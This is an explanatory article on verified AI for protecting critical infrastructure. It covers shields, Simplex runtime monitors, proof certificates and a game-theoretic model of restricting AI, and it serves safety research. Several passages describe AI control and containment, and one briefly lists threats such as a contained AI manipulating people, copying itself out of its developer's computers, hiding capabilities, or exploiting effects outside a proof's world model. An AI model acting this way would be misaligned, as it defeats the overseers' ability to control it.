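# Verified AI in bounded domains as a defence for critical infrastructure

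## What is being proposed, and what a guarantee covers

Verified AI in bounded domains is a proposal for protecting essential services such as electricity, water, transport and communications. Its supporters want to use AI where a mathematical proof can show, before anyone switches it on, that it will stay within safe limits. They would start with the equipment and software behind those services. Accidents would then do less damage, as would attacks by criminals, hostile states or an AI that nobody controls.

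A bounded domain is a setting, such as a reservoir or an electrical substation, whose relevant states, actions and disturbances engineers can write into a model. Open-world AI, which acts across many settings, has no such model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, rules out chatbots because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it formally. It considers power grids and supply chains good fits.

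### The parts of a guarantee

The usual definition comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which starts from a weakness of testing, the method developers now mostly use to check AI systems. Testers can find bad behaviour and fix it, but they cannot show that none is left. A guarantee needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which is a formal statement of the outcomes that are not allowed. A verifier then works out whether the AI meets the specification in that model, and provides a proof certificate as evidence. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so people need to trust only that program.

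On this definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should express a level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, which should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification. Formally, the system is a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$, where $\pi$ is the policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and $m$ is the world model. The specification $\psi$ assigns the policy a value between 0 and 1 in that model, and the verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

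The definition is looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests. It includes a proof that something never happens, a reliable upper limit on its probability, and even an estimate that converges on the right answer as the computer runs for longer. It also sets no requirements for how the AI works internally, so the AI can be an opaque neural network as long as the verifier can establish what it needs to about the network's outputs.

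### A tank, a pump and an inequality

Take a water tank that overflows above 100 cubic metres. Water flows in at a rate that nobody controls, though never faster than 6 cubic metres a minute. An AI sets the pump, which can remove anything from 0 to 8 cubic metres a minute. If $x_t$ is the volume at minute $t$, $w_t$ the inflow over the next minute and $u_t$ the amount pumped out, the world model is one line:

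$$x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t - u_t, \qquad 0 \le w_t \le 6, \qquad 0 \le u_t \le 8$$

The specification is that $x_t \le 100$ at every minute. The AI has to choose $u_t$ without knowing the coming inflow, so a pump setting is safe only if it copes with the largest inflow in the model:

$$x_t + 6 - u_t \le 100$$

At 90 cubic metres the pump can stay off, because the level can reach at most 96. At 97 the pump must remove at least 3, and at 100 it must remove 6, which it can do. Every safe level therefore has a safe pump setting. This is enough to prove that a tank that starts below the limit stays below it as long as the controller satisfies the inequality.

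The guarantee requires nothing of the AI if a separate program checks the inequality before each command reaches the pump. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a program a shield. To limit interference, its shield corrects a command only when the command could lead to a violation of the specification. This approach avoids having to verify the AI itself, which remains hard. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that drew on more than 100 conference participants, judged that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

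The model of the inflow is deliberately crude, giving a range instead of a forecast. Specialists call this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows everything that can really happen and some things that can't. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes this its main reply to the objection that no model matches the world. A statement such as "the inflow is below 6" can be true without being exact, and the proof only needs it to be true. But the resulting system is cautious, so if the true inflow rarely passes 2, the pump will often run unnecessarily.

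Now suppose a storm brings in 11 cubic metres a minute. When the tank holds 97, the AI pumps out 3, as the inequality permits, and a minute later the volume has reached 105. The proof is still correct, but it established only that the tank will not overflow if the inflow stays at or below 6, and the storm exceeded that limit. Song and colleagues attach the same condition to formal verification in general, which they say gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

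An engineer could widen the assumption. With a limit of 8 the proof still holds, though the pump must now remove 5 when the tank is at 97. With a limit of 11 no proof exists, because the pump falls behind by 3 every minute and no controller can change that. The engineer would then need a bigger pump or a more detailed model. For instance, if such storms never last more than ten minutes, a tank that holds no more than 70 when the storm arrives will not overflow with the pump at full power, but the operator must keep 30 cubic metres of storage empty in advance.

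Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of error is at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. With one-minute steps and a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, the formula guarantees a probability of only 59% over a year, or 525,600 steps. To promise 99.9% for the year, the engineer would need to reduce the chance of error to about two in a billion per minute.

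The specification can also be flawed, even when the model is perfect. A controller that always runs the pump at full power will never let this tank overflow, but it will leave the town without water. Song and colleagues distinguish verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?), and a proof certificate covers only verification.

### A slow pump and a backup

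Real equipment takes time to respond. If the pump needs three minutes to start moving water, checking one minute ahead against the limit of 100 is no longer enough. At 90 with the pump off, the next level can't exceed 96, so the check passes. But if an operator orders the pump on at 96, another 18 cubic metres may arrive before it starts moving water, which would take the level past the limit. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

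Levels up to 82 are recoverable. If someone orders the pump on at one of these levels, the tank gains at most 18 before the pump starts, so it peaks at no more than 100 and then falls by at least 2 a minute.

This suggests using two controllers. An advanced controller, the AI, runs the pump day to day and tries to save electricity. A backup controller simply turns the pump on and keeps it on, and engineers prove that this prevents an overflow from any recoverable level. A runtime monitor allows the AI's command if the level one minute later will still be recoverable, even with the largest inflow. The AI can therefore turn the pump on or off at any level up to 76. Above 76, the monitor will not let the AI leave the pump off, and hands control to the backup until the level has come down.

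The monitor checks one minute ahead and the backup's proof covers everything after that, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI's plans for the next hour or year. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* puts the minimum look-ahead at two time steps, which leaves one for switching to the backup. This design answers the criticism that guarantees over short periods are too weak to be useful.

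The number 82 serves as the proof certificate. A checker only needs to confirm that 82 plus 18 does not exceed 100 and that the pump outpaces the inflow. For a power grid with thousands of interacting variables, finding the equivalent of 82 is the hard part, and supporters hope AI will help with it. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, proposes letting AI search for such certificates while keeping the program that checks them small. Under the plan, the main controller, monitor and backup would be certified as one system.

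Engineers know the arrangement as Simplex. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier, and describes a monitor and a backup that engineers certify in advance. That is easy for a backup with one rule. For machinery with more complicated dynamics there may be no direct way to build a trusted backup, and Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for one. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment under software control.)

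In their black-box version, neither controller needs a proof. At each step the AI issues a command, and the backup planner, which may also be a neural network, extends it into a full plan. For the tank, a plan might be "pump off this minute, then on for good". A decision module tests the plan against the model and accepts it only if the system stays safe at every step and would stay safe for ever if the last command were repeated. The module stores an accepted plan and sends its first command to the equipment. If the plan fails the test, or the calculation takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it stored. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller does, as long as it starts with one permanently safe plan and the decision module is correct. The module's tests also need an accurate model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*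 uses the name "black-box simplex" for its own example of a main controller with a backup, but the backup in that example has its own proof, as in the older design.

Mehmood and colleagues tried the method on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The neural networks that steered them apart were derived from a system that most analysts had studied with only two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, which was set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, they stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the module kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. These results support the logic of the design, but they are weaker evidence about real aircraft, because simulated aircraft behave exactly as modelled.

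A runtime monitor can also detect when the model is failing. If the meter on the inlet pipe shows 7 cubic metres a minute, the assumption behind the proof is already false, and the operator should know before the tank is full. Switching to the backup may not be enough, because its proof used the same limit of 6. If the backup orders the slow pump on at 77 during the storm, the tank overflows in the third minute. In an example about self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues address this problem by giving the backup a more modest specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. For the tank, that might mean a spillway, which needs no pump and does not rely on inflow staying within the limit of 6.

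### What people mean by hardening

Hardening a system means changing it so that attacks succeed less often or do less damage. Writers on this subject use the word for quite different projects. The tank example illustrates only one of them, the verified controller, in which AI operates equipment and the proof concerns physical quantities such as water levels and voltages. Ammann lists water and wastewater operations and electricity dispatch among the possible applications.

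Verified software is another project. AI helps to write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and may then have no further role. The pumping station runs ordinary code. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the director of ARIA's programme, names a verified firewall as his leading candidate. The firewall would secure connections for power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once used dedicated wires and now cross the internet. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, also outlines a verified server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to distant machines. The proof would show that the server either handles a message according to the standard or rejects it, whatever bytes an attacker sends. The world model here mostly describes how code executes and what an attacker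 can transmit, which is much easier to specify than the behaviour of a river.

Another proposal is to put gatekeepers at physical chokepoints, where they let an action through only if it provably meets a specification. The standard example is the DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues count synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early targets. They also describe a much more ambitious AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. Refusing sequences on a fixed list is a property of software, but judging an unlisted sequence requires a model of how molecules cause disease.

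Success in one of these projects is weak evidence that the others will succeed. A verified firewall would not have kept the tank from overflowing in the storm, and a verified pump controller does not help once an intruder can replace it.

### Accidents and opponents

The tank's proof already covers one kind of attack. It holds for every inflow from 0 to 6, whether the rate is set by rain or by a saboteur working an upstream valve that cannot deliver more than 6. Formal methods often treat the environment as an opponent in this sense. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield by solving a game in which the environment moves, the system replies, and the system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to a small grid world where an adversary chases the AI agent. The software computes the shield once, before training,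 and assumes the adversary makes the worst possible moves.

The difficulty is an attacker who acts outside the model's assumptions. Suppose someone tampers with the level sensor so that it shows 60 when the tank holds 95. The monitor's check passes, the AI leaves the pump off, and the tank can overflow within a minute. Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against accidents such as storms, worn parts and operator errors. A good model can cover most of these because nobody is deliberately looking for its gaps. Security means protection against a person or an AI that is. The formula $(1-\epsilon)^n$ assumes that the model has a small chance $\epsilon$ of failing each minute, but an attacker who has found a gap can choose when to exploit it, which makes $\epsilon$ close to 1 for that minute.

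Designers can include some attacks in the world model by adding a threat model, which states what the attacker can and cannot do. The guarantee then covers only the attacks that the threat model allows for. ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real routes of attack, and that components the proof assumes are sound may fail in use. ARIA's claim excludes social engineering (tricking people into giving access), misconfiguration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. It estimates that attacks not relying on phishing, social engineering or compromised suppliers account for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so flawless software everywhere would leave more than half of that cost in place. ARIA is therefore also hiring a team of attackers, who will get one week in every eight to try to break what the other teams have proved.

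## The case that verified AI can end the period of danger

In the most ambitious version of the proposal, verified systems such as a pump controller that protects one tank would eventually protect society so well that developers could release AI with no restrictions. David Dalrymple made that case in *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety* (2024), the thesis on which ARIA based its programme. He also used a small game-theoretic model to show when rivals would have reason to go along with it.

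### A temporary restriction

The argument is about how to end the acute risk period, the years when a misused or uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe that society could not withstand. In 2022, before he joined ARIA, Dalrymple published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* under the name davidad. In it he looked for an AI system that would help people end this period ethically, without creating catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. The 2024 thesis relies on society becoming so robust that a rogue AI, one that escapes human control, can no longer do irreparable damage. The period could also end if every powerful AI became trustworthy, but the thesis does not rely on this.

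Under the plan, researchers would first convince scientists around the world that it is possible to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The players able to build superhuman AI would then agree to use it only in such systems. They would use these systems to defend humanity against rogue AI, and would release unrestricted AI only once the risk had fallen to an acceptable level. Dalrymple says the wait should be shorter than 15 years, and that the restricted systems should meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value that unrestricted AI would have delivered.

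The thesis divides the technical work between AI systems of different strength. Models of roughly human ability help scientists write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change. The system that acts in the world may be far more capable than any human, but operators deploy it only with a valid proof certificate. In a July 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple compares this to keeping uranium in a containment vessel. He would give a contained superintelligence only problems with a single correct answer. The AI could then answer or refuse, but it could not advance a plan of its own by choosing among several acceptable answers.

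The thesis gives little detail on how such systems would defend humanity. In the interview, Dalrymple gives the example of a superintelligence running a factory that builds more factories to make protective masks. The proof would only need to show that the robots make masks and nothing else, such as drones, without establishing which genetic sequences are dangerous. He is more confident about cyberattacks, which he considers the one kind of attack that defenders can fundamentally stop.

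The plan may not be able to deliver even a robot factory. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) explained a forerunner of the plan, and a later reviewer of the post found it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way. The reviewer considered such a factory roughly the minimum needed for the AI to be useful.

In the same post, Dalrymple explained why he expected rivals to join a coalition. Decision-makers would find it easier to join if they could see how the coalition would govern the resulting AI and why that would leave everyone better off. They would also have to believe that even the winner of a race runs a real risk of catastrophe. His roadmap called for the leading laboratories to make a collective commitment in 2024 or 2025, or by 2028 at the latest. An international consortium would follow by 2029, early enough that people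 who want faster progress would not experience it as a slowdown. Kolly and Segerie worried that the laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and that the plan could quickly fail if they did not all agree.

### The two-player model

Whether rivals would pay that price is the subject of the model in the thesis's appendix. Two players each choose between restricted AI, which they use only with guarantees, and unrestricted AI. One of them then wins the race, and there may or may not be an accident. An accident is worth 0 to both players, whoever caused it. Winning with unrestricted AI and no accident is worth 1. Dalrymple fills in the rest with these assumptions:

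- If the winner's AI is unrestricted, the chance of an accident is 50%. If it is restricted, the chance is 0.6%.
- Players who make the same choice each win half the time. A restricted player wins against an unrestricted one only 5% of the time.
- Whoever loses to unrestricted AI keeps a fraction $\beta$ = 10% of the winner's value, provided there is no accident.
- Whoever loses to restricted AI keeps at least 99% of the winner's value, because Dalrymple envisages restricted AI as a multilateral project.
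- Winning with restricted AI and no accident is worth $\alpha$, the fraction of unrestricted AI's value that the restriction leaves intact.

The 50% figure comes from a mathematical argument about the least confident estimate one can give. It reflects ignorance about the risk and is not based on evidence.

The value of $\alpha$ depends on how long the restriction lasts. For the first $T$ years, restricted AI earns a fraction $\alpha_0$ of what unrestricted AI would have earned. After that the danger is over, the players release unrestricted AI, and they earn the full amount. Returns in later years count for less, by a factor of $\gamma$ per year. Dalrymple sets $\gamma = 1/1.0533$, using the US federal funds rate of the time (5.33%) to represent the patience of large investors. Then $\alpha$ is the discounted value of all future returns with the restriction, divided by their discounted value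 without it:

$$\alpha = \frac{\int_0^T \alpha_0 \gamma^t \, dt + \int_T^\infty \gamma^t \, dt}{\int_0^\infty \gamma^t \, dt}$$

The integral of $\gamma^t$ from 0 to $T$ is $(1-\gamma^T)/(-\ln\gamma)$, and from $T$ onwards it is $\gamma^T/(-\ln\gamma)$. The whole denominator is $1/(-\ln\gamma)$, so the logarithms cancel:

$$\alpha = \alpha_0(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T$$

The first term is the value of the restricted years, and the second is the value of everything after release. In Dalrymple's example of a successful programme, $T$ is 10 years and $\alpha_0$ is 16.9%. Since $\gamma^{10}$ is about 0.595, $\alpha$ is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

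This is enough to work out what a player can expect in each of the four cases:

- **Both restrict.** The player wins or loses with equal probability, and the two results are worth almost the same. With a 0.6% chance of an accident, the payoff is 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.657) = 0.66.
- **Only the rival restricts.** The player wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident. The payoff is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 = 0.51.
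- **Only the player restricts.** The player usually loses, and then keeps a tenth of the winner's value if there is no accident. The payoff is 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- **Neither restricts.** The payoff is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.28.

| Payoff to the player | Rival restricts | Rival does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Player restricts | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player does not restrict | 0.51 | 0.28 |

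A player does better by restricting if its rival restricts (0.66 against 0.51) and by racing if its rival races (0.28 against 0.08). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Either both restrict or both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by racing whatever the rival does, so mutual restraint is unstable even though both players would prefer it to a mutual race.

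*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes a similar view to Dalrymple's, describing a race between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, which has the same two equilibria. If this is right, an agreement should be easier to reach than it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

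Still, with two stable outcomes, the players can get stuck in the bad one. In Dalrymple's example, restricting raises a player's payoff by about 0.15 if the rival also restricts and lowers it by about 0.19 if the rival does not. A player should therefore restrict only if at least 57% confident that the rival will do the same.

### How long the players can wait

Recomputing the model from the thesis's parameters shows how good the plan has to be. Mutual restraint is stable as long as neither player would gain by racing alone:

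$$0.994 \times 0.995\,\alpha \;\ge\; 0.475 + 0.05 \times 0.994 \times 0.99\,\alpha$$

This holds when $\alpha$ is at least about 0.505, which means that restricted AI, including the unrestricted years that follow it, must preserve slightly more than half the value of unrestricted AI. If restricted AI earns 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn during the wait, the wait can last at most about 14.2 years, so the 15 years in Dalrymple's headline condition is slightly too long. At 15 years and 5%, $\alpha$ is 0.486, and restricted AI would have to earn about 8.6% to reach the threshold.

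The game is a prisoner's dilemma between a lower threshold of about 0.278 and 0.505. Below the lower threshold, both players prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, which Dalrymple calls deadlock. A later version of the thesis describes a chart with three marked points. The table gives the recomputed $\alpha$ for each, using the appendix's 16.9% for the last point instead of the 20% in the chart's description.

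| Point on the chart | Years of waiting | Value in the meantime | $\alpha$ | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag hunt |

The programme was meant to change what powerful players believed, and so move them from the top row to the middle one. Its intended proof of concept was an AI system that outperformed existing operations in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, and would be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. But the middle row is only just a stag hunt, because mutual restraint is only slightly better for a player than racing alone. A player would therefore need to be about 87% confident that the rival would restrict before doing the same. Even if a demonstration persuaded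 everyone of the 13 years and the 6%, diplomats would still have to do most of the work of building trust.

The formula also shows that the interim earnings matter much less than how long it takes for the defences to be good enough. Mutual restraint would be stable for a wait of up to 13.1 years even if restricted AI earned nothing. Earning 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn adds about one year. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple estimates that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify as problems with unique answers. That is a share of today's GDP, not of what unconstrained AI would earn, but even if restricted AI earned 12% of the latter, the limit would rise only to 15.9 years. Success in running grids and supply chains can help to persuade people that the method works, but in this model the profits do little to keep an agreement stable.

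How long the players can wait depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1% a year, with interim earnings of 5%, they could wait about 74 years. At 10% a year, even Dalrymple's successful programme falls short, with an $\alpha$ of 0.489, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An interest rate may be a poor guide to the patience of a government that fears military defeat or a company that fears bankruptcy.

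The formula also simplifies by assuming that unrestricted AI earns the same amount every year and that players who wait lose only the earnings they missed. If early use brought gains that compounded, players would lose more by waiting than $\alpha$ indicates.

### How much danger the players have to see

The game also changes with the assumed risk of unrestricted AI. If everything else in Dalrymple's successful example stays the same, mutual restraint is stable only if the chance of an accident is at least 34%. Above about 93%, restricting is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dalrymple's own chart of this relationship uses a discount rate of 1%, which lowers the thresholds to about 9% and 90%, so mutual restraint can be stable at a much lower risk when the players are more patient.

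Higher risk also discourages racing in other models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common hazard. Low risk sustains perpetual racing in their model, while high risk rules it out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) derives numerical thresholds for a different game. Two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each, while a player who races against a safe rival expects 121.6 points if no disaster follows. Racing against a safe rival therefore has a lower expected score than developing safely once the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51.5%. Between that level and about 92%, there are two stable outcomes. At higher risks, only mutual safety is stable.

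With those payoffs, Dalrymple's assumed 50% would leave racing as the only stable outcome. But in the experiment's game, a disaster takes away only the unsafe player's payoff, whereas in Dalrymple's an accident ruins both players. The comparison suggests that the stag hunt depends on particular payoffs and that any exact threshold deserves little weight.

The more serious difficulty is what people believe about the risk. By the time of the interview, Dalrymple himself put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%. He says that an agreement would be very easy if everyone believed the risk was 50% or more, but that they do not, and that perceived risk has been falling since about 2024. He now considers a coordinated slowdown infeasible, and thinks some players would prefer to race even if everyone else could somehow slow down. ARIA had moved the programme towards a general toolkit by the time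 of the interview.

His model supports him on this. With a 5% chance of an accident, and everything else as in the successful example, a player who races alone expects 0.94, compared with 0.66 for mutual restraint. A 1% discount rate narrows the gap to 0.95 against 0.91. Dalrymple's estimate covers several kinds of catastrophe, including war and misuse, so it does not exactly match the accident in the model. The estimate would have to be far off for the game to become a stag hunt again at the original discount rate.

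Dalrymple also makes an argument against a general slowdown that doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Late in 2025, Reuters reported a large Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, whose machines chipmakers need for the most advanced processors. Dalrymple argues that China's leaders have enough reason to expect the project to succeed that a general slowdown is unworkable, even if the project fails.

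### Assumptions the model does not defend

Dalrymple presents the model as the simplest possible framework, and some of its omissions affect whether the plan could work. One is that it includes only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same assumption about a race to artificial general intelligence, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also take part. More players make trust harder. Suppose a player who restricts faces five rivals who decide independently, and the player's payoff falls to 0.08 if even one of them races. The player needs to be 57% confident that all five will restrict, which means about 89% confidence in each.

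The players must also be able to see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In the later version of the thesis, ARIA would partly remedy this by publishing its language for world models and proofs, along with the checking software, so that each side could check certificates from the other's AI systems against internationally agreed rules. But a certificate that one system is safe cannot rule out that the player has another. Dalrymple points out in the interview that a state could hide a data centre under a mountain, and that AI development has no equivalent of the fallout and seismic waves that reveal a nuclear test.

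Freely available models raise a different problem, because the people who download them never have to agree to any restrictions. In the game-theoretic model, if both players restrict, the outcome is a restricted AI by definition. In reality, a third party with a sufficiently capable open model could cause the accident during the waiting years. This omission matters because the players are meant to spend those $T$ years preparing defences against rogue AI. If they both keep the agreement, any rogue AI in that period must come from a failure of their own containment or from someone the game leaves out.

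Dalrymple now thinks it would be feasible and useful for the United States and China to stop publishing their most capable models. The public would use them through services that block dangerous requests. He argues that both countries could accept this while continuing to race, because neither would give up its own military or economic use of AI. The arrangement would reduce the danger from third parties but would not produce the mutual restraint that the 2024 plan needs.

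The restricted systems could add to the danger if their methods leaked, because a technique for making AI reliably satisfy any specification would also work for a harmful one. The later version of the thesis acknowledges that success in this part of the programme would make misuse substantially easier, so it calls for doing that research in a secure environment, with confidentiality agreements and controls on publication.

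The assumption that carries the most weight is that the defences will be sufficient after $T$ years. The model contains no attackers, no infrastructure and no account of how defences improve. Its user simply chooses $T$, and when that year arrives the danger is over. If hardening never ends the danger and the restriction stays in place for ever, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero and $\alpha$ falls to $\alpha_0$, or 0.169. Recomputing the payoffs gives this table:

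| Payoff if the danger never ends | Rival restricts | Rival does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Player restricts | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Player does not restrict | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Unrestricted AI is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and both players prefer a mutual race (0.28) to permanent mutual restraint (0.17). The game is therefore a deadlock, even though the players still believe that racing has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

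The players might instead release unrestricted AI on schedule and discover that the defences were inadequate. One can represent this by raising the 0.6% chance of an accident on the restricted path to include failure after release. With a ten-year wait and interim earnings of 16.9%, mutual restraint remains stable until that chance reaches about 24%. The agreement could therefore hold despite considerable doubt about the defences, but not if they had a 50% chance of failing, because each player would then expect 0.33 from mutual restraint and 0.49 from racing alone.

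## The case that verified AI adds resilience without ending the danger

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) makes a smaller claim for the same technology. She says that guarantees are no cure for AI risk and may not succeed at all, but she thinks they deserve serious investment, largely because they could secure critical infrastructure. This would limit the havoc that malicious people or AIs could cause, and society would keep its ability to steer while AI becomes much more powerful.

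Dalrymple's 2024 plan was fragile because his two-player model needs rivals to hold back and a year in which the defences become good enough. Ammann's argument depends on neither. A water company that installs one verified component becomes a little harder to attack, whatever foreign governments do. But her version sets no date when the danger ends, so society still has to get through the acute risk period by other means as well. Ammann wants guarantees to be one part of a wider portfolio. Her approach also suits a world in which AI improves over years rather than weeks, the setting she discusses in *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from January 2026.

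### Which AI, and which domains

Ammann's proposal concerns AI that is beyond the level at which it could greatly help a malicious person do large-scale harm, but that could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. AI in this range might manipulate the people who talk to it, copy itself out of its developer's computers, or do research that improves its own abilities. Ammann thinks today's tests and safety training are probably inadequate for such AI. She proposes containing these systems so that people can get useful work from them without having to trust their goals.

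The upper limit makes sense because a proof covers only the effects in the world model. An AI that found an effect unknown to physics could use it without violating the proof. It might be hard to tell when an AI had passed that limit, especially if the AI had reason to hide it.

Ammann looks for domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. She rules out chatbots, as well as problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. Electricity demand can average out. If each household's use varies independently, with a standard deviation as large as its mean, the standard deviation of the total for $n$ households is $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the total's mean, or 0.1% for a million homes. An engineer can model that total, but not a single control-room operator, who may be tired or tricked by an attacker. The averaging also fails if an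 attacker hacks a million water heaters and turns them all on at once.

A proof about a controller doesn't cover an operator who has permission to override it. This exclusion matters for infrastructure because people run these systems.

### Many narrow guarantees

Each guarantee is narrow, but Ammann argues that the process of producing guarantees could be general. If AI makes it easy to write world models, specifications and proofs, engineers can repeat the work for many systems. Her examples include verified hardware, bug-free rewrites of existing software and a way of screening DNA for dangerous viral proteins, as well as power, water, transport and supply chains. Engineers could also reuse a world model when a new AI comes out, which would spread the work of building it over several AIs.

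The overall protection is less clear, because the chances of failure accumulate across systems. If each of 100 systems is guaranteed to have at most a 0.1% chance of failure a year, the guaranteed chance that all of them get through the year is only about 90%. The systems also depend on each other. The proof for a waterworks may assume a supply of electricity, while the proof for a power station assumes a supply of cooling water. Both proofs can be correct without covering the case where the two supplies fail together, which requires a proof about the combined system.

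Ammann makes this problem central to the theoretical work in her 2026 thesis for ARIA. She wants a common mathematical language that lets engineers combine small models into large ones, even when one model describes software and another describes the flow of a liquid. Without such a language, engineers could verify many components of a water system and would still be far from verifying the whole system.

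### Proofs between parties that distrust each other

Ammann also thinks checkable proofs can help people cooperate. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a grid company's controller keeps the voltage within limits. If the company offers only test results, the regulator has to trust the company's choice of tests or ask for commercially sensitive details. With a proof, the regulator can run the checking program itself. The company could keep its design secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* extends the idea to agreements about AI, such as a limit on how much computation a cluster of machines may use for training.

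The hard part is showing that a valid proof describes the installed equipment, which could have a hidden back door or manufacturing defect. Ammann proposes binding the certificate to the device cryptographically, using special hardware. She accepts that this requires confidence that nobody has tampered with the hardware, so sceptics would have to trust the chip maker instead of the grid company on some points.

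In 2026 Ammann still listed this as an open problem. Her thesis gives more modest examples, such as a regulator accepting a supplier's safety case, or one team building on a component that another team has verified. These seem much easier to achieve than an agreement between rival states, because the parties already have contracts, inspectors and courts.

### Infrastructure that a hostile AI could not subvert

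In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want far more than added resilience. They call their approach the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, and they want infrastructure to be safe even against an AI that surpasses the best human hackers. Their reason is that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.

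Tegmark and Omohundro's design has two parts. Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Provably compliant hardware checks the proof and runs only code that has a valid one. An AI that broke into a substation's network could send any program to the processor, but the processor would run it only if the program provably obeyed the substation's rules. Tegmark and Omohundro say that all critical infrastructure needs both parts, and that the proofs must cover how systems fit together. They would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories and supply chains that produce those chips.

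For 15 years, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros. This has been cited to show how badly people protect infrastructure now, but it is an odd example, because software that provably launches a missile only on the correct code would have accepted eight zeros. The mistake was in the choice of code, and a proof would have caught it only if someone had thought to require a hard-to-guess code in the specification.

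The plan also needs a global standard binding on every maker of powerful hardware. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro worries that even small models running on phones may soon be powerful enough to cause harm, in which case controlling data centres would not be enough. He adds that defending against physical attacks requires a model of the device and proofs against a class of attacker that goes beyond common practice today. Ammann's version is weaker but easier to start, because a verified component can protect a pumping station while the rest of the world runs ordinary chips.

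### Why ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's programme began with Dalrymple's larger ambition. In April 2025 ARIA was funding nine British teams to work on guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). It had also reserved £18m of the programme's £59m for a non-profit to develop the specialised machine learning needed to produce guarantees.

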